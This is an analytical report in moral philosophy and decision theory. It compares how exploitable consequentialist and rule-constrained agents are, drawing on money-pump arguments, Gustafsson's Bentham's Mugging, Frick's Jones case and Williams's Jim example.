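# Are consequentialist or deontological agents easier to exploit by money pumps and blackmail?

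## The two kinds of agent and the two kinds of exploitation

An agent is exploitable if someone who knows how it chooses can use that knowledge to gain at the agent's expense. Philosophers and economists have studied two ways of doing this. In a money pump, the exploiter offers a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that together leave it worse off by its own standards than if it had declined them all. In blackmail, which here includes extortion and ransom, the exploiter tries to get a concession by threatening to do something he would not otherwise do.

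An agent's moral theory bears on both money pumps and blackmail because it affects how the agent chooses. A consequentialist agent looks only at results. A deontological agent also follows rules about its own acts, even where breaking them would bring better results. Either kind might seem easy to exploit. A blackmailer apparently need only threaten a bad enough outcome to sway an agent that cares only about outcomes, and any adversary who learns of a rule that an agent will never break knows something the agent will not do. Testing these suspicions requires a careful account of the two kinds of agent and of what counts as a loss for each.

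### Outcomes and rules

A consequentialist agent picks the act whose outcome, or expected outcome, ranks highest on some ordering of outcomes. The ordering can be based on anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* gives the example of a theory on which an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas. The theory is absurd but still consequentialist, because it judges acts only by their consequences. Some philosophers reserve the word for theories whose ordering is the same for everyone, so that a killing by one person counts as exactly as bad as a killing by another, whoever does the ranking. This report uses the word more broadly, to include agents that rank outcomes from their own point of view.

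A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes to represent how an agent ranks them and, under risk, how strongly it prefers one to another. Utility represents the agent's preferences, not necessarily its happiness, so an agent that cares only about goats can have a utility function too. When the agent is unsure what an act will lead to, it calculates the act's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. The basic slogan in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. If utility is the number of lives saved, an even chance of saving ten people or none has an expected utility of 5, so it is better than saving four for certain.

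Suppose an agent maximises total welfare, the sum of how well everyone's life goes, but never kills anyone with its bare hands. The rule is deliberately odd so that it rarely applies, and the agent nearly always acts as a pure welfare maximiser would. If an adversary can get more out of one of these agents than the other, the rule must be the reason.

That rule is a deontological constraint, which forbids the agent to do a certain kind of act even to prevent more acts of that kind. Suppose that two men are each about to strangle a victim, and that the agent could stop them both by strangling one innocent bystander. A pure welfare maximiser would do it, other things being equal, because one death is better than two. So would an agent that wanted to minimise bare-handed killings worldwide, but the constrained agent would not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological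 Ethics* (2007), the most familiar deontological theories require each agent simply to obey the norm, not to maximise how often people obey it. Robert Nozick used the name "utilitarianism of rights" for the contrasting view, which treats respect for rights as one more good to produce. The encyclopedia's entry on consequentialism points out that an agent with this view would violate one right to prevent two such violations, even if it ranked every violation of a right as worse than every other kind of loss.

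Deontologists disagree about whether a constraint may ever be broken. *Deontological ethics* (McNaughton and Rawling, 2011) contrasts the traditional Catholic teaching that one may never intentionally kill an innocent person with views on which a constraint may sometimes be broken, especially when nothing else would avert a catastrophe. The rule in the example may never be broken.

They also disagree about what counts as doing the forbidden thing. In some of the theories that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, the rule applies to what the agent intends, in others to what it causes, and in others only to killings that it both intends and causes. In one of the encyclopedia's cases, a man must drive terrorists to the place where they will kill a policeman, or else lose his family. On the view that enabling a killing is not the same as causing it, no categorical rule stops him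 from driving, though one would stop him from killing the policeman himself. An adversary of the bare-hands agent would similarly want to know whether its rule covers hiring a strangler, or holding down a violent man at some small risk of killing him.

A policy specifies what an agent would do in every situation it could face, including those it never will. The constrained agent and the pure welfare maximiser might behave identically for a lifetime and still have different policies, because they would act differently if the strangling case arose. This hypothetical part of a policy matters particularly to blackmailers, because they exploit what a target would do if threatened. An agent's exposure is how much an adversary who knows its policy can make it lose, on a stated measure of loss.

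### The professor and the dean

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) opens with a case adapted from a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes. A university has offered a professor contract A, a full professorship at a salary of $5,000. Two other contracts are on the dean's desk: B, an associate professorship at $5,500, and C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers A to B, because A carries more prestige for only slightly less money, and prefers B to C for the same reason. But the professor prefers C to A, because the $1,000 difference in pay outweighs the difference in prestige.

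The dean has heard about the professor's preferences and offers to replace contract A with C for a payment. The professor gives him $20 and takes C. The dean then mentions that B is more prestigious than C and pays only a little less, so the professor gives him another $20 for B. Finally, the dean remarks that A is more prestigious still, and the professor gives him a third $20 for A. The professor now has the contract he started with and $60 less, and the dean offers him C again.

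The pump requires preferences that form a loop, each strong enough to outweigh the fee. Gustafsson thinks the second requirement is easy to meet, because anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another should prefer it by some margin, and so should be willing to pay some price, perhaps a tiny one, to switch. He also holds that the size of the loss doesn't matter, because paying anything for something one could have kept for nothing shows that the preferences are at fault. The size does matter for how exposed an agent is to exploitation, but the dean can increase the loss by going round the loop as often as he likes.

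People need not be stupid to have looping preferences like the professor's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) cites work in economics suggesting that such loops may be quite common, and gives the example of a man choosing among three jobs. At each step he overlooks a modest difference in pay for the sake of more stimulating work, but the difference between the first job and the last is too large to overlook, so he prefers the first. Gustafsson mentions a political example, a dedicated democrat who always prefers whatever most people prefer. If a third of the people rank A above B above C, a third rank B above C above A, and a third rank C above A above B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The democrat can therefore be pumped, even though each voter's preferences are orderly.

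The professor has no favorite among the three contracts, because for each one there is another the professor likes better. No utility function can represent these preferences, because A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. By the definition above, the professor is therefore not a consequentialist agent, no matter how much the professor thinks about salaries and titles when choosing. Looking ahead would protect the professor from this sequence of offers, but Gustafsson constructs others that exploit agents who look ahead.

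His aim is to defend expected utility theory as a whole. Call a probability distribution over outcomes a prospect. The theory holds that there is a function u, assigning a number to each outcome o, such that the agent finds prospect X at least as good as prospect Y exactly when

Σ u(o) pX(o) ≥ Σ u(o) pY(o),

where pX(o) is the probability of outcome o in prospect X, pY(o) is its probability in prospect Y, and the sums run over all the outcomes. As long as each prospect has only finitely many possible outcomes, four axioms are enough to guarantee that such a function exists.

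Completeness requires that, for any two prospects, the agent finds at least one of them at least as good as the other. Someone who cannot compare an apple with an orange violates completeness, but someone who is indifferent between them does not. Gustafsson tells the two apart by making one option slightly worse, which would lead the indifferent person to choose the other option but leave the person who cannot compare them as perplexed as before.

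Transitivity requires that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. The professor's preferences violate this requirement. A coffee drinker's preferences can violate it more mildly. Suppose she cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, so she is indifferent between the options in each pair. But she can taste the difference between one and three, and prefers three.

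Independence requires that a preference between two options stay the same when the same chance of a third outcome is mixed into both. Many people find this the hardest axiom to accept. Suppose someone prefers $1 million for sure to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of getting nothing mixed into each option, so reversing the preference violates independence.

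The continuity axiom rules out infinite differences in importance. If X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then some gamble between X and Z must be better than Y, and another must be worse. Someone violates this axiom if they prefer two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but would not accept any chance of death, however small, for the extra bar.

Gustafsson offers full money-pump arguments for Completeness, Transitivity and Independence, though they rely on further principles of rational choice that his opponents dispute. He claims only something close to a money-pump argument for Continuity. An exploiter can collect a fixed fee from someone who violates Continuity while giving up no more than an arbitrarily small chance of something valuable, but the violator need not suffer a sure loss. If the bare-hands agent treats the slightest chance of killing someone with its hands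 as worse than any loss of welfare, it has the candy-bar kind of preferences and violates Continuity, the axiom with the weakest money-pump defence.

Gustafsson's arguments show that some possible series of offers would exploit the agent. He also says explicitly that he is not trying to show that orderly preferences are useful, or that loops are likely to harm the agents who have them. How often a real adversary could arrange such a series is a separate question, and it matters to anyone asking how exposed an agent is.

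### Alice and Bob

The essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives a simple example of a threat. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each, and each values every extra dollar equally, so their payoffs in dollars can also be read as utilities. Alice has a button that would wipe out Bob's $10,000, but pressing it would cost her $500. She threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000.

Alice first decides whether to make the threat. If she does, Bob decides whether to pay. If he refuses, Alice decides whether to press the button. There are therefore four possible outcomes.

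| How it ends | Alice has | Bob has | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 | $20,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice presses the button | $9,500 | $0 | $9,500 |
| Bob refuses and Alice drops the threat | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |

The essay gives some rules of thumb for when payoffs like these make a threat workable: the threatener should have much to gain compared with what she could lose, the victim should have little to gain from refusing compared with what he could lose, and the threat should hurt the victim far more than it hurts the threatener. Alice is well placed by these tests. She could gain $1,000 or lose $500. Compared with paying, refusing would leave Bob $1,000 better off if she backed down and $9,000 worse off if she didn't. The button costs him twenty times what it costs her. The outcome still depends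 on which of them can commit first.

The table leaves out anything that happens afterwards. In practice, paying once may lead to more demands, so the true cost to Bob could be well above $1,000. For now, the example assumes a single round with no observers.

Alice and Bob both do better if Bob pays than if Alice presses the button, much as a buyer and a seller both do better if they agree on a price. The difference between extortion and trade depends on a default. The essay suggests, somewhat tentatively, that the default is what Alice would have done if she were just maximising her own utility, which is to leave the button alone. A trade makes both parties better off than the default, whereas Alice's proposal makes Bob worse off than the default whether or not he pays, unless she is bluffing.

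A default of this kind is a baseline, the situation used to measure a loss or a threat. Baselines can be hard to define. The essay's example is a law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency. A pure egoist would by default have walked past, so the law technically extorts help from him. Yet most people think the law is legitimate, and it could equally well be described as a trade.

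### Why coherent preferences do not stop a threat

Bob prefers more money to less, can compare any two sums, and weighs risks by their expected value. His preferences satisfy all four axioms, but he may still end the day with $9,000 or with nothing.

The professor's problem is different from Bob's. Gustafsson's main premise is that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something you could have kept for free by refusing all of the exploiter's offers. The professor could keep contract A without paying anything by refusing the dean's three offers, and only the professor's own preferences stand in the way. Bob can also refuse, but Alice then decides whether he keeps his $10,000. If he pays, he does not violate Gustafsson's principle, because he could not have been sure of keeping the money for free.

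The remedies also differ. If the professor came to prefer A to C, and so ranked the contracts in order from A down to C, the dean's first offer would fail and the pump would never start. Bob's preferences have no similar flaw to fix, because Alice is exploiting his wish to keep his money, which is entirely sensible. He could stop caring about money, but then he would no longer be the person whose interests were at stake. Or he could become someone who does not pay when threatened, which would change his policy but not his ranking of the outcomes in the table.

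The exploiters also differ in what they need and risk. The dean collects his fees each round and gives up nothing, without having to convince anyone of anything. Alice needs Bob to believe her threat, and carrying it out would cost her $500 and gain her nothing.

So even if we can prove that an agent has coherent preferences, we know very little about how it will fare against Alice. Conversely, an agent that hands over money under threat is often coherent, though an onlooker may easily assume it isn't.

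### Three measures of loss

So far the losses have been in dollars, which are usually what an exploiter cares about. But dollars are an unreliable measure of whether the victim has lost anything it values. As Gustafsson says in a note, money has no special connection with rationality, and freely losing money isn't irrational if one doesn't prefer having more of it.

The agent's own utility is the measure that fits the definition of a money pump. An agent loses on it when it ends up with something that it ranks lower than what it would otherwise have had. (The professor has no utility function over the contracts, but does prefer contract A with the $60 to contract A without it, and that is enough to count as a loss.)

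An outsider might instead count the welfare of everyone affected. Classic utilitarianism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, does this by adding up all the good and subtracting all the bad for all people or sentient beings, giving similar benefits the same weight whoever receives them. If a dollar does as much good for one person as for another, the dean's $60 doesn't change the total, and neither does Alice's $1,000 if Bob pays, because the money only moves between people. Such an outsider would regret only one event in either story, the pressing of the button, which leaves $10,500 less in the world.

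For an agent that maximises total welfare, the outsider's measure and the agent's own utility are the same. If such an agent were in Bob's position and paid Alice, it would be $1,000 poorer but would have lost nothing by its own standards, since it cares about Alice's dollars as much as its own. In practice, it would probably have had better uses for the money than Alice has. Its loss would then be the difference between the good it could have done with the money and the good Alice does with it, rather than the full $1,000.

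For the constrained agent, the measures disagree in a different case. Suppose a rich man offers it $1 million to strangle an innocent stranger, and it could save twenty lives by giving the money to clinics. It refuses, so it has $1 million less than if it had accepted. An outsider who counts only lives will say that refusing led to a net loss of nineteen, because twenty patients die and one stranger lives.

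Whether the agent has lost any of its own utility depends on whether its standards include the rule. If they do, it has lost none. The agent may rank strangling the stranger below everything else it could do, or it may not have the act among its options at all. Either way, refusing was the best option it had. It has lost utility only if we ignore the rule and score it by its welfare ranking alone, but that would be judging it as a pure welfare maximiser, which it is not.

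The choice of baseline also matters, because the agent is $1 million and nineteen lives worse off only in comparison with accepting the rich man's offer. If the rich man had never come to the door, the agent would be exactly where it is now on all three measures. The same is not true of the professor if the dean had never come to him, or of Bob, if he pays, had Alice never approached him.

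## The case that consequentialists are easier to exploit

Alice can blackmail Bob because her button controls his money. If the button wiped out a stranger's savings instead, Bob would have no reason to pay, since he cares only about his own. An agent that maximises total welfare would have a reason to pay, because it counts the stranger's loss as heavily as its own. Alice could therefore blackmail it by threatening to harm anyone, including herself.

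Suppose an agent always prevents a harm when doing so is less bad than the harm itself. An adversary who wants something from this agent can arrange for a harm worse than giving in to happen unless the agent complies. The agent will then comply, because that prevents the greater harm. Anyone who can create a harm and make it depend on what the agent does can therefore get the agent to do anything less bad than that harm.

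The argument applies to agents that care about other people, and only some consequentialists do. An agent that only wants more goats in Texas would pay nothing to save a human finger, though a blackmailer could extract a lot from it by threatening to shoot goats. A blackmailer can exploit an egoist only by threatening the egoist's own interests. Because the welfare maximiser cares about everyone, including the blackmailer, it looks more exposed than either of them.

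### When paying is worth it

Let C be the cost of complying and H the threatened harm, both measured in the agent's own utility. Let p be the amount by which complying lowers the probability of the harm. The agent complies when

p × H > C.

If the agent is sure that the harm won't happen if it pays, p is its credence in the threat, the probability it assigns to the adversary carrying out the threat after a refusal.

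Suppose a man says he will cut off a finger unless the agent gives him £10. The man would waste the money and the agent could do £10 worth of good with it elsewhere, so C is £10. The agent would ordinarily spend up to £5,000 to save someone's finger, so H is £5,000. The agent then pays whenever p is more than 10/5,000, or one in 500, so it can pay even when it is almost certain that the man is bluffing.

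If the agent's credence in the threat is 10 per cent, paying averts an expected harm of £500. The agent would therefore pay up to £500, far more than the £10 the man asks for. He could raise that limit by threatening two fingers or by making himself more believable. The condition sets no minimum for p, so a large enough harm could make up for a tiny probability.

Like Bob when he pays, the agent ends up better off than if it had refused. It would have done better only if the man had never approached it.

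### Bentham's Mugging

*Bentham's Mugging* (Gustafsson 2022) is a short comic dialogue between a mugger and Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism. The mugger gets around one version of Bentham's theory after another.

Bentham begins as an act utilitarian, who believes he ought to do an act if it would produce more utility than any alternative. When the Mugger asks for ten pounds without making a threat, Bentham refuses on the grounds that he would put the money to better use himself. The Mugger then says he will cut off one of his own fingers if Bentham doesn't pay. He explains that he is a deontologist and keeps his word. He shows Bentham a diagram of their situation, on which a thick line marks what he would do if Bentham kept the money.

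Bentham suggests that the Mugger should just keep his finger. The Mugger replies that an act utilitarian should care about what the Mugger would do, regardless of what he should do. He is right about act utilitarianism, which treats other people's future choices as facts to plan around. The fact that the Mugger could save the finger by changing his mind makes no difference to Bentham's calculation.

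Bentham next worries that paying might encourage copycats. The Mugger promises to keep the payment secret. Bentham is not entirely convinced, so the Mugger raises the threat to two fingers. Bentham then hands over the money, though he says he somehow feels he got mugged.

An act utilitarian counts a bad precedent as part of the cost of paying, so a blackmailer can outweigh it by threatening greater harm. Suppose a blackmailer demands £10 from Bentham and threatens to cut off a finger. Bentham thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the blackmailer will carry out the threat, values a finger at £5,000, and expects copycats to do £600 worth of damage if he pays. Paying would then avert an expected £500 of harm at a cost of £610, so he should refuse. If the blackmailer threatens two fingers instead, paying would avert an expected £1,000 of harm at the same cost, so he should pay. A believable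 promise of secrecy would also have worked, by reducing the expected damage from copycats.

When the two men meet again, Bentham has stopped wearing his utilitarian pin in public because it was costing him too much. The Mugger has lost money too. Some people who claimed to be act utilitarians refused to pay him, so he carried out his threats and then had to pay to have his fingers sewn back on. A threatener who keeps his word can misjudge his target, so he has a reason to prefer targets who advertise their principles.

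Bentham now calls himself a rule utilitarian. He believes he ought to follow the rule that prescribes the best possible combination of everyone's acts. In the best combination, Bentham keeps his money and the Mugger keeps his finger, so the old scheme fails. The Mugger then mentions a ten-pound course in effective benevolence that would turn him into an effective altruist like Bentham. The best combination now has Bentham paying and the Mugger taking the course, so Bentham concludes that he should pay. He then notices that, according to the new poster, the Mugger would in fact keep the money.

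The Mugger replies that this is irrelevant for a rule utilitarian, and he is again right about the theory. Act utilitarianism let him exploit what he would do, even though he could do better, whereas rule utilitarianism lets him exploit what he could do but won't. The new scheme involves no threat, so a theory that resists threats can still be open to fraud.

To allow for people who break the rules, Bentham next adopts the theory that he should follow the code of rules that would be best if the overwhelming majority internalised it. That leaves room for a deviant minority, to which the Mugger presumably belongs. But the Mugger announces that if the overwhelming majority ever did internalise a code, he would too. Bentham therefore has to test the rules by imagining a world in which the Mugger has internalised them. In the actual world, most people have not internalised the code and neither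 has the Mugger, so he would pocket the money. The Mugger exploits the difference between the imagined world where Bentham chooses his rules and the actual world where he follows them.

Bentham gives up on rules and returns to act utilitarianism, amended so that saving people from harm no longer counts if they can save themselves. The Mugger can still decide not to cut off his finger, so saving it doesn't count. Before leaving on an errand, the Mugger asks whether the theory also ignores harms that people could have avoided by choosing differently earlier. Bentham says it doesn't, since he ought to save a man drowning in a pond even if the man went in freely.

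The Mugger comes back having made a binding arrangement with a thug, who will cut off the Mugger's finger unless Bentham pays. No one can now call it off. Because the Mugger can no longer save himself, the harm counts again, and the theory ignores the fact that he arranged it. If the theory also discounted harms people had brought on themselves, Bentham could refuse to pay, but he would also leave the man in the pond to drown. Neither discount would help Bentham if the thug threatened to cut off someone else's finger.

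Bentham's last theory, "Mugging-Restricted" act utilitarianism, requires him to do the act that produces the most utility, provided that it doesn't make him vulnerable to blatant muggings, threats or blackmail. With this theory, he finally keeps his ten pounds. The Mugger complains that Bentham can't say what a mugging is, that the theory is ad hoc, and that it doesn't explain why giving in would be wrong. Bentham more or less admits all this, but replies that the theory saves him money, which makes up for its inelegance.

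The complaint about explanation is serious for a utilitarian. Whenever the new clause changes what Bentham does, he chooses an act with less utility than paying, since otherwise he would not need the clause. He has found no reason to give up his original belief that anyone's finger matters more than ten pounds.

Gustafsson stipulates that the Mugger would carry out his threats and that Bentham knows it. In real life, Bentham would have to guess, and few people would give up a finger for ten pounds. But the threshold for paying is so low that he would need only a slight suspicion that the Mugger would do it.

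### Jones at the door

Johann Frick described a similar case in 2016. Jones, a single man with no dependents or friends, comes to a householder's door with a pistol and credibly threatens to kill himself unless the householder pays him $20.

Frick used the case against contractualism, on which an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. He argued that contractualism mistakenly allows the householder to refuse. He thought that even nonconsequentialists should accept that it is wrong not to avert an awful outcome when doing so takes only a trivial sacrifice and nothing else of comparable moral importance is at stake. He argued that to reach the right verdict about Jones, contractualists need to borrow from consequentialism the idea that an outcome can be bad impersonally, apart from any one person's claim against it.

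Critics of Frick drew the opposite lesson in 2024. They thought the householder may refuse to pay, and they objected to utilitarianism because it seems to require payment. Our intuitions about the case are not entirely reliable, because most people who behaved like Jones would be ill or desperate, and we should help them for that reason. The critics therefore asked readers to suppose that Jones is sane, doesn't especially need the money, and remains free to put the pistol down.

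They added cases in which giving in seems more obviously wrong. A man threatens to smash his own expensive new car unless his neighbour mows his lawn. The car is worth far more than a few hours of mowing, so a utilitarian neighbour apparently has to mow it. Jones might demand the householder's little finger, removed painlessly under anaesthetic, instead of the $20. Or a childless couple might threaten to kill themselves unless a single parent gives them her baby. If the child would have as good a life with the couple, and the mother's loss is less bad than two deaths, then setting aside long-run effects, it is hard to see how a utilitarian could tell her to refuse.

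The critics reason that rational adults are responsible for looking after their own interests when they can do so with little or no sacrifice. Jones can save his life by not pulling the trigger. Since nothing stands in his way, the critics hold that the householder has no duty to pay, however bad Jones's death would be and however cheaply someone else could prevent it. The householder may still pay out of kindness. Lai (2026), in *Extortions, Threats To Self-Harm, and Resistance*, likewise holds that a mere threat cannot transfer responsibility for one's own well-being to other people.

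This principle resembles Bentham's discount for avoidable self-harm and has the same gap. In a variant called Bomb belt, Jones has strapped himself into a belt of his own design, which may go off and kill him unless the householder feeds a $20 bill into the trigger. The critics agree that the householder should now pay. Jones is entirely to blame for his situation, but, as with the Mugger's thug, he can no longer get out of it by himself. If Jones knew the critics' argument, he could get around the principle by wearing the belt instead of bringing the pistol.

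In another variant, Jones and Smith, Jones brings a second man, Smith, and threatens to shoot him unless the householder pays. Jones controls the outcome as much as in the original case, since he can simply lower his pistol. But Smith cannot protect himself, and the critics think the householder has a duty to pay. They would also pay more to save Smith than to save Jones in his belt.

Many deontologists would also pay $20 to save Smith, because they accept a duty to rescue people from serious harm when the cost is small. The constrained agent from the earlier examples would pay too, since its only rule is against killing people with its bare hands. Deontologists usually limit how much the duty of rescue can require, so one might refuse to give up his life savings for Smith, whereas a welfare maximiser would keep paying as long as the expected harm exceeded the cost. A blackmailer with a hostage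 may therefore get less from the deontologist, but he can use the same method on both.

*Can States Resist Migration Blackmail While Protecting Migrants?* (Sharp 2025) considers cases in which one state threatens to create a migration crisis on another's borders unless the other makes political or economic concessions. The target state may have legitimate interests in resisting, but the migrants have strong interests in reaching protection and avoiding harm. Like Smith, they are third parties who may suffer if the target refuses.

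Self-threats can also work on people who never think about total welfare. In the journal *Analysis*, Lai describes members of Stop Adani in Queensland who locked themselves to railway tracks so that coal trains could not run without probably killing or badly injuring them. A rule against running people over is enough to make a driver stop. Lai calls this tactic moral blackmail because it makes the target choose between doing what the blackmailer wants and doing something wrong.

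Lai thinks such tactics can be justified insofar as the protesters only add to decisive reasons their targets already had. Lai also thinks that responsibility for self-harm doesn't always stay with the person who threatens it. Injustice can make it unreasonably hard for people to look after themselves, and the target may already have a duty to do what the protesters demand. If the target refuses and the protesters carry out their threat, the target may be partly responsible. These exceptions don't apply to Jones, who has no grievance and no claim to the $20.

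### Threats that demand a wrongful act

Jones and the Mugger ask only for money, and neither the consequentialist nor the deontologist thinks it wrong to hand that over. A blackmailer might instead demand something that a constraint forbids. Suppose a man wants an enemy dead and threatens to kill five other people unless the agent strangles that enemy.

Let p be the amount by which complying lowers the probability of the five deaths. A pure welfare maximiser that counts each death equally will strangle the blackmailer's enemy if 5p > 1, or p > 0.2. The blackmailer then gets someone with no grudge against the victim to commit the murder for him. An agent with an absolute rule against strangling people refuses however high p is, and would also refuse if the blackmailer threatened to kill five hundred.

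The rule protects people by changing what the blackmailer can gain. Suppose his enemy's death is worth 10 to him and the effort and risk of killing the five are worth −2. He gains 10 by threatening a welfare maximiser that believes him. If he threatens the constrained agent, he gains nothing by backing down and loses 2 by carrying out the threat. If he knows about the rule, he has no reason to make the threat, so all six people live, whereas the enemy dies if the agent is a welfare maximiser. Even an outsider who counts only lives would therefore prefer the rule, although the agent doesn't follow it in order to save lives.

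This protection works only if the blackmailer knows about the rule. Otherwise he may make the threat, meet a refusal, and kill the five. He must also want the enemy dead more than he wants the five dead, because a man who would happily kill the five anyway loses nothing by making the threat. The wording of the rule matters too. The agent in this example objects only to killing with bare hands, so a well-informed blackmailer would tell it to use a gun. If the rule had an exception for catastrophes, he could look for a threat large enough to trigger it, though a threat to kill thousands might be harder to make believable than a threat to kill five.

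Believing that an act is always wrong may not stop someone from doing it. Suppose a gang breaks into a couple's house and orders the husband to torture his wife, threatening to torture her longer and more cruelly if he refuses. At other houses, the gang has carried out this threat when refused and kept its word when obeyed, and the wife begs him to obey. A deontologist can hold that torture is always wrong and still conclude that the husband should do it, because failing to protect her would be a graver wrong. He would still wrong her by torturing her, and the gang would have made him do what it wanted. A constraint therefore makes an agent harder to blackmail only if it determines what the agent does, rather than just how guilty the agent should feel afterwards.

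Some philosophers would say that the welfare maximiser makes its mistake much earlier, when it takes responsibility for the five deaths. Bernard Williams gave an influential version of this criticism in "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973). In his example, a traveller named Jim arrives in a South American town where a captain is about to have twenty captives shot. The captain offers Jim, as an honoured guest, the privilege of shooting one of them, and will let the others go if he accepts. If Jim declines, all twenty will die.

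Williams thought that Jim should probably shoot. He objected to the utilitarian's reasoning, which treats Jim as being as responsible for deaths he fails to prevent as for deaths he causes. Williams called this doctrine negative responsibility. He thought it ignored the difference between Jim's killing someone and the captain's killing people because of what Jim does. He also thought it made a person's decisions depend, without any clear limit, on what other people were planning. The blackmailer relies on this dependence when he plans to kill five people and expects the welfare maximiser to adjust its conduct to his plan.

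Alan Gewirth used a related idea in 1981 to defend an absolute right. Terrorists order a man to torture his own mother to death and threaten mass killing if he refuses. Gewirth argued that the man must refuse, and that if the terrorists then carry out the threat, they are responsible for the deaths and he is not, because their own free choice comes between his refusal and the killings. A threat gives a blackmailer no leverage over an agent that reasons this way, as long as he demands something the agent's principles forbid. Williams's view gives less protection, because he allowed that the number of lives at stake could outweigh the agent's reasons for refusing.

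Jim's captain isn't a blackmailer, though. He meant to shoot the twenty captives before Jim turned up, and he wants nothing from Jim. The captives would be no safer if Jim were famous for never killing anyone. If Jim followed an absolute constraint against killing, nineteen people he could have saved would die, whereas the same constraint would lead to no extra deaths against a well-informed blackmailer who only wants his enemy dead. The constrained agent does better than the welfare maximiser against the blackmailer but worse with the captain, because only the blackmailer chose his plan with the agent's response in mind.

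### Precedent and reputation

Consequentialists can reply that a sensible agent looks further ahead than Bentham did. People who pay blackmailers get more blackmail, and so do their neighbours. An agent that considers these effects will often refuse to pay on consequentialist grounds.

The number of further payments needed to outweigh the good of paying Jones depends on the size of his demand. In the earlier example of the rich man's offer, $1 million given to clinics would save twenty lives, or one life for every $50,000. At that rate, the $20 Jones demands would save 1/2,500 of a life. If paying him lowers the probability of his death by 10 per cent, it does as much good as giving the clinics $5,000. Suppose that everyone who copies Jones asks for the same sum and gets it, so that nobody dies. Paying Jones would then have to lead to about 250 more payments before it did more harm than good.

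If Jones had asked for $2,500, two more payments would have been enough. So worries about precedent protect a welfare maximiser well against large demands but little against small ones, and they protect it better when the payment is public. A blackmailer who understands this will ask for a modest sum and, like the Mugger, offer to keep the payment secret.

Frick's critics had doubts about the reply even where it applies. Nobody knows how many people would act like Jones, and an agent that refuses to pay in order to deter future threats takes a real risk that this Jones will die. If thirty householders in a row turn him away and he then shoots himself, the $600 they save hardly makes up for his life. Turning him away may also just send him next door. And when a householder does pay, most of the money isn't lost, because Jones has it.

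The critics also expected few people to try Jones's scheme, since many householders would refuse and a man who means what he says could end up dead. They offered this as a reason to doubt that giving in would do much damage. It also limits how much a welfare maximiser can lose to blackmail. If threats are rare, the agent rarely gives in. If threats become common because people know that it gives in, future demands count for more in its decision, and at some point it should start refusing. A welfare maximiser that predicts its adversaries well should therefore avoid the worst losses, though it would still occasionally give in to someone like Jones.

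Reputation is not always a reason to refuse. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, a threat's effects on observers can matter a great deal when the same parties may make or face threats again, and these effects can favor either refusing or giving in. Refusing may discourage the next blackmailer, but if the threatener then publicly carries out his threat, the next target will find him easier to believe.

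A general rule of refusing might do better than case-by-case decisions. If everyone knew that householders always paid, more people would try the scheme, perhaps so many that always paying would no longer be the best rule. A man with Jones's plan would gain nothing by risking his life if householders were known never to pay. A rule utilitarian who judges rules by such effects could favour refusing, although it is hard to be confident without knowing how many people would threaten themselves under each rule.

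The difficulty for an act utilitarian is that one decision may have little influence on what blackmailers expect. Sunstein (2026) discusses this in *Act Utilitarianism, Rule Utilitarianism, Rebellion, Resistance*, in connection with the Trump administration's 2025 efforts to punish law firms, universities and others. He argues that people who decide by the likely consequences may bring about bad ones, and that they might need rule utilitarianism, or commitment to a deontological norm, to solve a collective action problem.

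Suppose an official threatens ten firms. A firm loses 1 if it gives in and 5 if it is punished. The official would have to drop the campaign if most of the firms refused. A firm that expects the others to give in will give in too, even if it cares about all ten firms equally, because by refusing alone it would lose 5 and help nobody. The firms therefore lose 10 in total, though they would have lost nothing if all had refused.

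The ten firms would reach the better result if they all followed a rule against giving in, whether for its good effects or because they thought giving in was wrong in itself. But Sunstein warns that such a rule isn't guaranteed to accomplish anything. If one firm follows it while the other nine give in, that firm loses 5 and the official carries on.

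## The case that constrained agents are easier to exploit

A rule against strangling protects people from a well-informed blackmailer because he can predict that the agent will refuse. But other adversaries can exploit this predictability. If they know what the agent will never do, they can offer to do it for a fee, or attack without fearing that response. If the rule has exceptions, they can lead the agent through a series of choices in which an exception applies at one choice but not the next.

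A rule can make an agent give something up without exposing it to a money pump, as when the agent turns down the rich man's $1 million. A scheme is a money pump only if the agent would have done better, by its own standards, to decline every offer.

### Hiring a strangler

The constrained agent won't strangle a bystander to stop two men from strangling a victim each, but its rule forbids only killings it commits itself. If a contractor offers to strangle the bystander for a fee, the agent should accept, because one death is better than two. At the clinics' rate of $50,000 a life, it should pay up to $50,000. A pure welfare maximiser would avoid the fee by strangling the bystander itself.

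The contractor could profit from this repeatedly by doing the act for a fee whenever the agent's rule forbids its best option. Each time, the outcome is the same as if the agent had no rule, except that the agent has paid the contractor.

The obvious reply is that the contractor is selling a service. Someone with a rule against carrying water pays for deliveries, just as someone who can't fly buys plane tickets. The airline profits from its customers' inability to fly, but they are better off for having the airline. The agent is also better off, by its own standards, accepting the contractor's offer than declining it, so the contractor isn't running a money pump.

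The comparison with flying also supports a more general defence of constrained agents. If a rule removes some acts from an agent's options, and the agent ranks the remaining options coherently, it chooses like a welfare maximiser that is physically unable to strangle anyone. Being unable to do something doesn't make an agent's preferences cyclic, though it can leave the agent poorer.

If the contractor sent the two stranglers himself, he can leave the bystander alone and charge the agent for calling them off. A pure welfare maximiser would pay up to $50,000, because it could otherwise strangle the bystander and lose only one life. The constrained agent would pay up to $100,000, because it would otherwise have to let both victims die. The rule doubles the maximum ransom by forbidding the less harmful alternative to paying. This is blackmail rather than a money pump, because the agent can't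 keep the victims safe by declining.

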